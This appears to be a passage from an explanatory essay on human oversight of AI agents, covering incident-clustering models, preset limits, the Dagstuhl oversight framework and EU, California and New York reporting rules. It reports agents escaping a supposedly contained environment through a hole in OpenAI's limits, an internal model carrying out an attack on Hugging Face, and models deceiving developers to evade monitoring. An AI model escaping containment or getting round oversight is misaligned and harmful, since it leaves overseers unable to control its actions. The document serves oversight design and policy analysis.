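**incidents per hour now = base rate + the sum, over all past incidents, of added amount × e^(−decay rate × hours since that incident)**

Suppose the base rate is 0.1 incidents an hour, and each incident adds 0.6, which decays at a rate of 1 per hour. Just after one incident, the rate is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. If no other incident occurs, it falls to about 0.32 after one hour and 0.13 after three.

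The long-run average is higher than the base rate because incidents cause more incidents. Each one directly causes 0.6 others on average, those cause 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 more, and so on. Each incident that arises on its own therefore leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 incidents in total, counting itself, so the long-run average is 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 an hour. If checking halves the number each incident directly causes to 0.3, the long-run average drops to about 0.14 an hour. If each incident directly caused one or more others on average, the rate would keep rising instead of settling at a stable average.

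Based on the same numbers, a supervisor with limited time should check closely right after an incident and less closely later. If complete checking removes all of the added risk while it lasts but doesn't change the base rate, three hours of it would prevent about 1.7 incidents if it began right after an incident, but only about 0.3 if it began during a quiet period.

Anticipation lowers the base rate, for example when engineers fix a fault before the agent meets it. Halving the base rate here lowers the average to 0.125 incidents an hour, slightly better than the 0.14 from halving the added amount. Halving the base rate helps more if each incident causes less than two thirds of another on average, and halving the added amount helps more above that. This comparison assumes that both improvements are equally expensive and that all incidents are equally bad. Even so, a company can measure how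 many further incidents each one causes before it divides its staff between anticipation and response.

### Does the takeover model fit real agents?

Yan and colleagues tested whether past incidents help predict new ones. Using AgentLogs, a collection of records from coding agents, they fitted one model that included past incidents and one that didn't. They scored both on 78 sessions they had set aside, which contained 52 incidents.

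The model that included past incidents predicted the timing of incidents better than the model without them, by 10.0 nats (a unit of log probability), with a 90% interval from 3.0 to 17.6. Averaged over the 52 incidents, this is roughly equivalent to assigning each one a 20% higher probability. Past failures also improved predictions in a second test, which used 9,017 decisions, including 270 failures, from ODCV-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work on tasks whose goals conflict with their constraints.

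The evidence for clustering is promising but limited. Only eight of the 78 sessions contained more than one incident. An earlier test on 26 sessions showed a smaller gain that could have been due to chance. Yan and colleagues chose the larger test set after exploring the data, and they call the analysis exploratory.

Task difficulty could also explain the pattern. A hard task makes every step more likely to fail, so an early failure would predict later ones even if it caused none of them. The comparison accounts for factors such as the code project and how long the session had run, but it can't fully capture how hard each task was. If difficulty explains most of the clustering, an early failure is still a good reason to look at the session, but correcting it may not prevent the next one.

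The takeover decisions come only from simulations. Yan and colleagues trained a program by trial and error to decide how much a simulated person should check and how urgently to switch control. Its score rose with the project's progress and fell with instability, supervision and handovers. The program scored −93.6 when the AI started in charge, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout. It scored −94.7 when a person started in charge, compared with −96.0 for keeping the person there. The scores have no meaning outside the simulation, but they show that switching control can work better than leaving either the AI or the person in charge throughout, if the simulation's assumptions hold.

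The best amount of human control varied enormously with those assumptions:

| Simulated conditions, starting with the AI in charge | Time under human control |
|---|---|
| Standard | 46.4% |
| Each incident adds half as much risk | 0.9% |
| Each incident adds 1.5 times as much risk | 73.6% |
| Fixed cost of human control 25% lower | 76.0% |
| Fixed cost of human control 25% higher | 13.7% |

When the cost of using people rose, the program used them less, and incidents increased from 5.1 to 6.2 per run. This follows from the program's score, which weighs the project's gains against its costs and includes harm to outsiders only if somebody adds it. Doubling the fee for each handover made the program switch less often, so whichever side started in control tended to keep it.

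A company therefore can't use this model to set a staffing level until it has measured how strongly its own agents' incidents spread and how much checking weakens that spread. Yan and colleagues assume that checking has this effect. Their closest support is research in which outside feedback, including feedback from people, helped AI repair its code.

They also assume that the supervisor sees incidents promptly. In the invented example, if a person learns of an incident two hours late, about 86% of the further incidents it will directly cause have already happened. Taking control then would achieve much less than the model predicts, just as a skilled responder can fail when alerted late.

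Two more of the model's assumptions matter for serious failures. First, clustering changes how often incidents happen but not how bad they are, so the model can't represent a series of small errors that leads to an irreversible one. Second, the supervisor controls only how likely a switch is at each moment, not exactly when it happens. Yan and colleagues state that this isn't an emergency stop and that critical incidents may need an immediate override. The model fits a coding project that is slowly going wrong much better than an agent that is about to wipe a database.

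### People who set the limits

In the last design, people do most of their work before the agent starts. They decide which systems it can reach, how much it can spend, what it must never do, and what should trigger a pause or a call to an engineer. They have to anticipate problems, but usually at a more general level than predicting a particular failure.

That difference makes the job easier than the fault-tree experiments might suggest. Nobody can list every way an agent could fail, but an engineer can come much closer to listing every password and permission it has. She can then ask what would happen if the agent misused each one, without knowing why it might.

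Manheim and Homewood explain why such limits are rarely enough alone. Automatic limits work without human oversight only if designers describe every relevant part of the system and every situation in which the limits must apply. Designers can do this for a fuel injector pump, which works too fast for people to supervise, but not for an agent if its surroundings keep changing or nobody has restricted what it may do.

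Preset limits may still be the only defence when agents work together in ways too fast or complicated for people to follow. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may not be feasible for such systems, which might also need guardrails before deployment. Yan and colleagues call permissions and separate environments "the first line of defense" and want adaptive supervision for the remaining decisions. These are informed opinions rather than test results, but Replit's separation of test databases from live ones shows the appeal of preset limits, since it protects live data regardless of how an agent interprets its permissions.

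The limits may have a hole nobody knows about, as OpenAI's did. A company should therefore set its triggers as if the barrier might fail, for example by pausing any agent that contacts a machine outside it. That would catch many kinds of escape, but only if the agent can't reach the software that detects the contact.

The designs cover some of each other's weaknesses. Limits reduce how many actions need approval, a pause gives people time when a limit fails, and an AI responder can handle routine incidents so that people have time to revise the limits. If separate groups of people revise the limits and respond to incidents, the two groups need to talk often, because the responders will be the first to see where the limits fail.

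### Can the overseers actually do the job?

A company can adopt any of these designs and still give people a job they can't do. Gaube and colleagues offer a framework for checking whether this has happened. It grew out of a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, and combines ideas from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. The framework defines oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce risk. Oversight counts as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person present isn't enough.

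The framework lists three conditions for monitoring and two for intervening. Cases from trading, aviation and AI show how oversight can fail on each:

| Condition | Question to ask | A case where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Information is available | Can overseers get the facts they need in time? | Citigroup's pop-up window didn't show the total value of the order |
| They detect it | Will they notice the signs of trouble? | Knight Capital's staff didn't read 97 warning emails |
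| They interpret it correctly | Will they understand what the signs mean? | OpenAI's staff treated the June 2026 alert as harmless |
| They are able to act | Do they have the authority, skill and willingness? | Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system |
| The action is feasible | Will it work in these conditions? | The pilots of Ethiopian flight 302 couldn't turn the trim wheel |

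Oversight can fail when a single condition is unmet, so a company that buys a better dashboard may gain nothing if its staff aren't allowed to stop the system. The conditions apply to anticipation as well as response, as OpenAI's handling of its testers' doubts about GPT-4o showed.

Gaube and colleagues also separate three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person corrects a single output before it does harm, as a radiologist might correct an AI-written report. In systemic oversight, developers review results from many cases, often over days or weeks, and then redesign or retrain the system. In compliance oversight, someone such as a hospital's compliance officer enforces laws and contracts. Real-time oversight is mostly response, while systemic oversight uses past failures to anticipate future ones. A company that reassigned its developers to real-time response would lose systemic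 oversight.

The seminar's participants tried the framework on hiring, air traffic control, automatic insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they wrote down who was responsible for what and found that two official overseers might each rely on the other to act. The exercise can expose such problems on paper, but nobody has yet shown that organisations that use it have fewer accidents.

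### What the rules ask for

Lawmakers have mostly combined anticipation and response. The main examples are Article 14 of the EU's AI Act and two state laws that cover developers of the most advanced AI models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The Bank of England's ideas and the Dagstuhl framework, which have no legal force, also combine the two.

| Rule or proposal | Anticipation | Response |
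|---|---|---|
| Breeden's speech | Stress tests and simulations of AI traders | Market-wide stops and fast recovery |
| Dagstuhl framework | Guardrails, redesign and retraining | Monitoring and intervention while the system runs |
| Article 14 | Oversight measures decided before the system goes on sale | Power to override or stop the system |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and risk assessments | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
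| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety protocols | Incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency |

Even the response measures need a lot of preparation. Breeden wants authorities to expect cyberattacks that disrupt many firms at once. She suggests a system that lets one bank provide another's basic services during a crisis, as Ukraine arranged in 2022, and a requirement that key firms be able to rebuild their core computer systems from scratch. Neither depends on knowing how the attack will happen, so both fit Wildavsky's idea of general resources, but they have to be built before the attack.

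The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers of AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". An agent that stops halfway through a job might not be in a safe state.

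The article doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face from camera footage, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border work is exempt. Requiring approval is reasonable here because a match may lead to serious action against someone and can usually wait for two people to check it.

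Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 EU amendment, delayed its start to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

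One reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI. Human oversight is especially hard to standardize. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it remains difficult to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists, but needs a realistic drill to find out whether anyone would press it in time.

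### Reporting deadlines that start too late

California's law has been in force since January 2026. Its preventive half requires developers to publish safety frameworks, update them every year, and report on a new model's capabilities and risks before release, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains. Every three months, large developers must also send the state an assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. This requirement is useful because an internal model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

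Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovery, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It ordinarily requires a report within 72 hours after the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also has a 24-hour rule for imminent danger. New York's financial regulator receives the reports and may pass them to other agencies.

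The Center for AI Safety argues that governments need these reports so they can intervene before an incident becomes a catastrophe. But California's definition of a critical safety incident makes that difficult. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds, and all of them require harm that has already happened:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
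- A catastrophic risk does actual harm. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes such risks as ones that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds a fourth case, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Only this case can give the state a warning before anyone is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it could have counted only as this fourth case.

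The usefulness of both deadlines depends heavily on when they start, as that attack shows. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until July 20, 2026, a week after the break-in ended. Counted from that day, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 23 and a 15-day deadline on August 4, both far too late for a government to help stop the attack.

If the reporting deadlines had run from the June 27 alert instead, a 72-hour report would have been due on June 30, eight days before the agents got back onto the internet. A 15-day report would have been due on July 12, in the middle of the break-in. But the June alert probably didn't meet the legal definition of an incident.

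Regulators who want reports in time to act could also require companies to disclose near misses, such as an agent leaving an environment that was supposed to contain it. Many of the reports would describe harmless events, so regulators would need staff who could pick out the dangerous ones. Companies might also look less hard for near misses if reporting one meant paperwork or bad publicity, so the rule would work better if regulators kept the reports confidential and didn't fine companies for what they disclosed.
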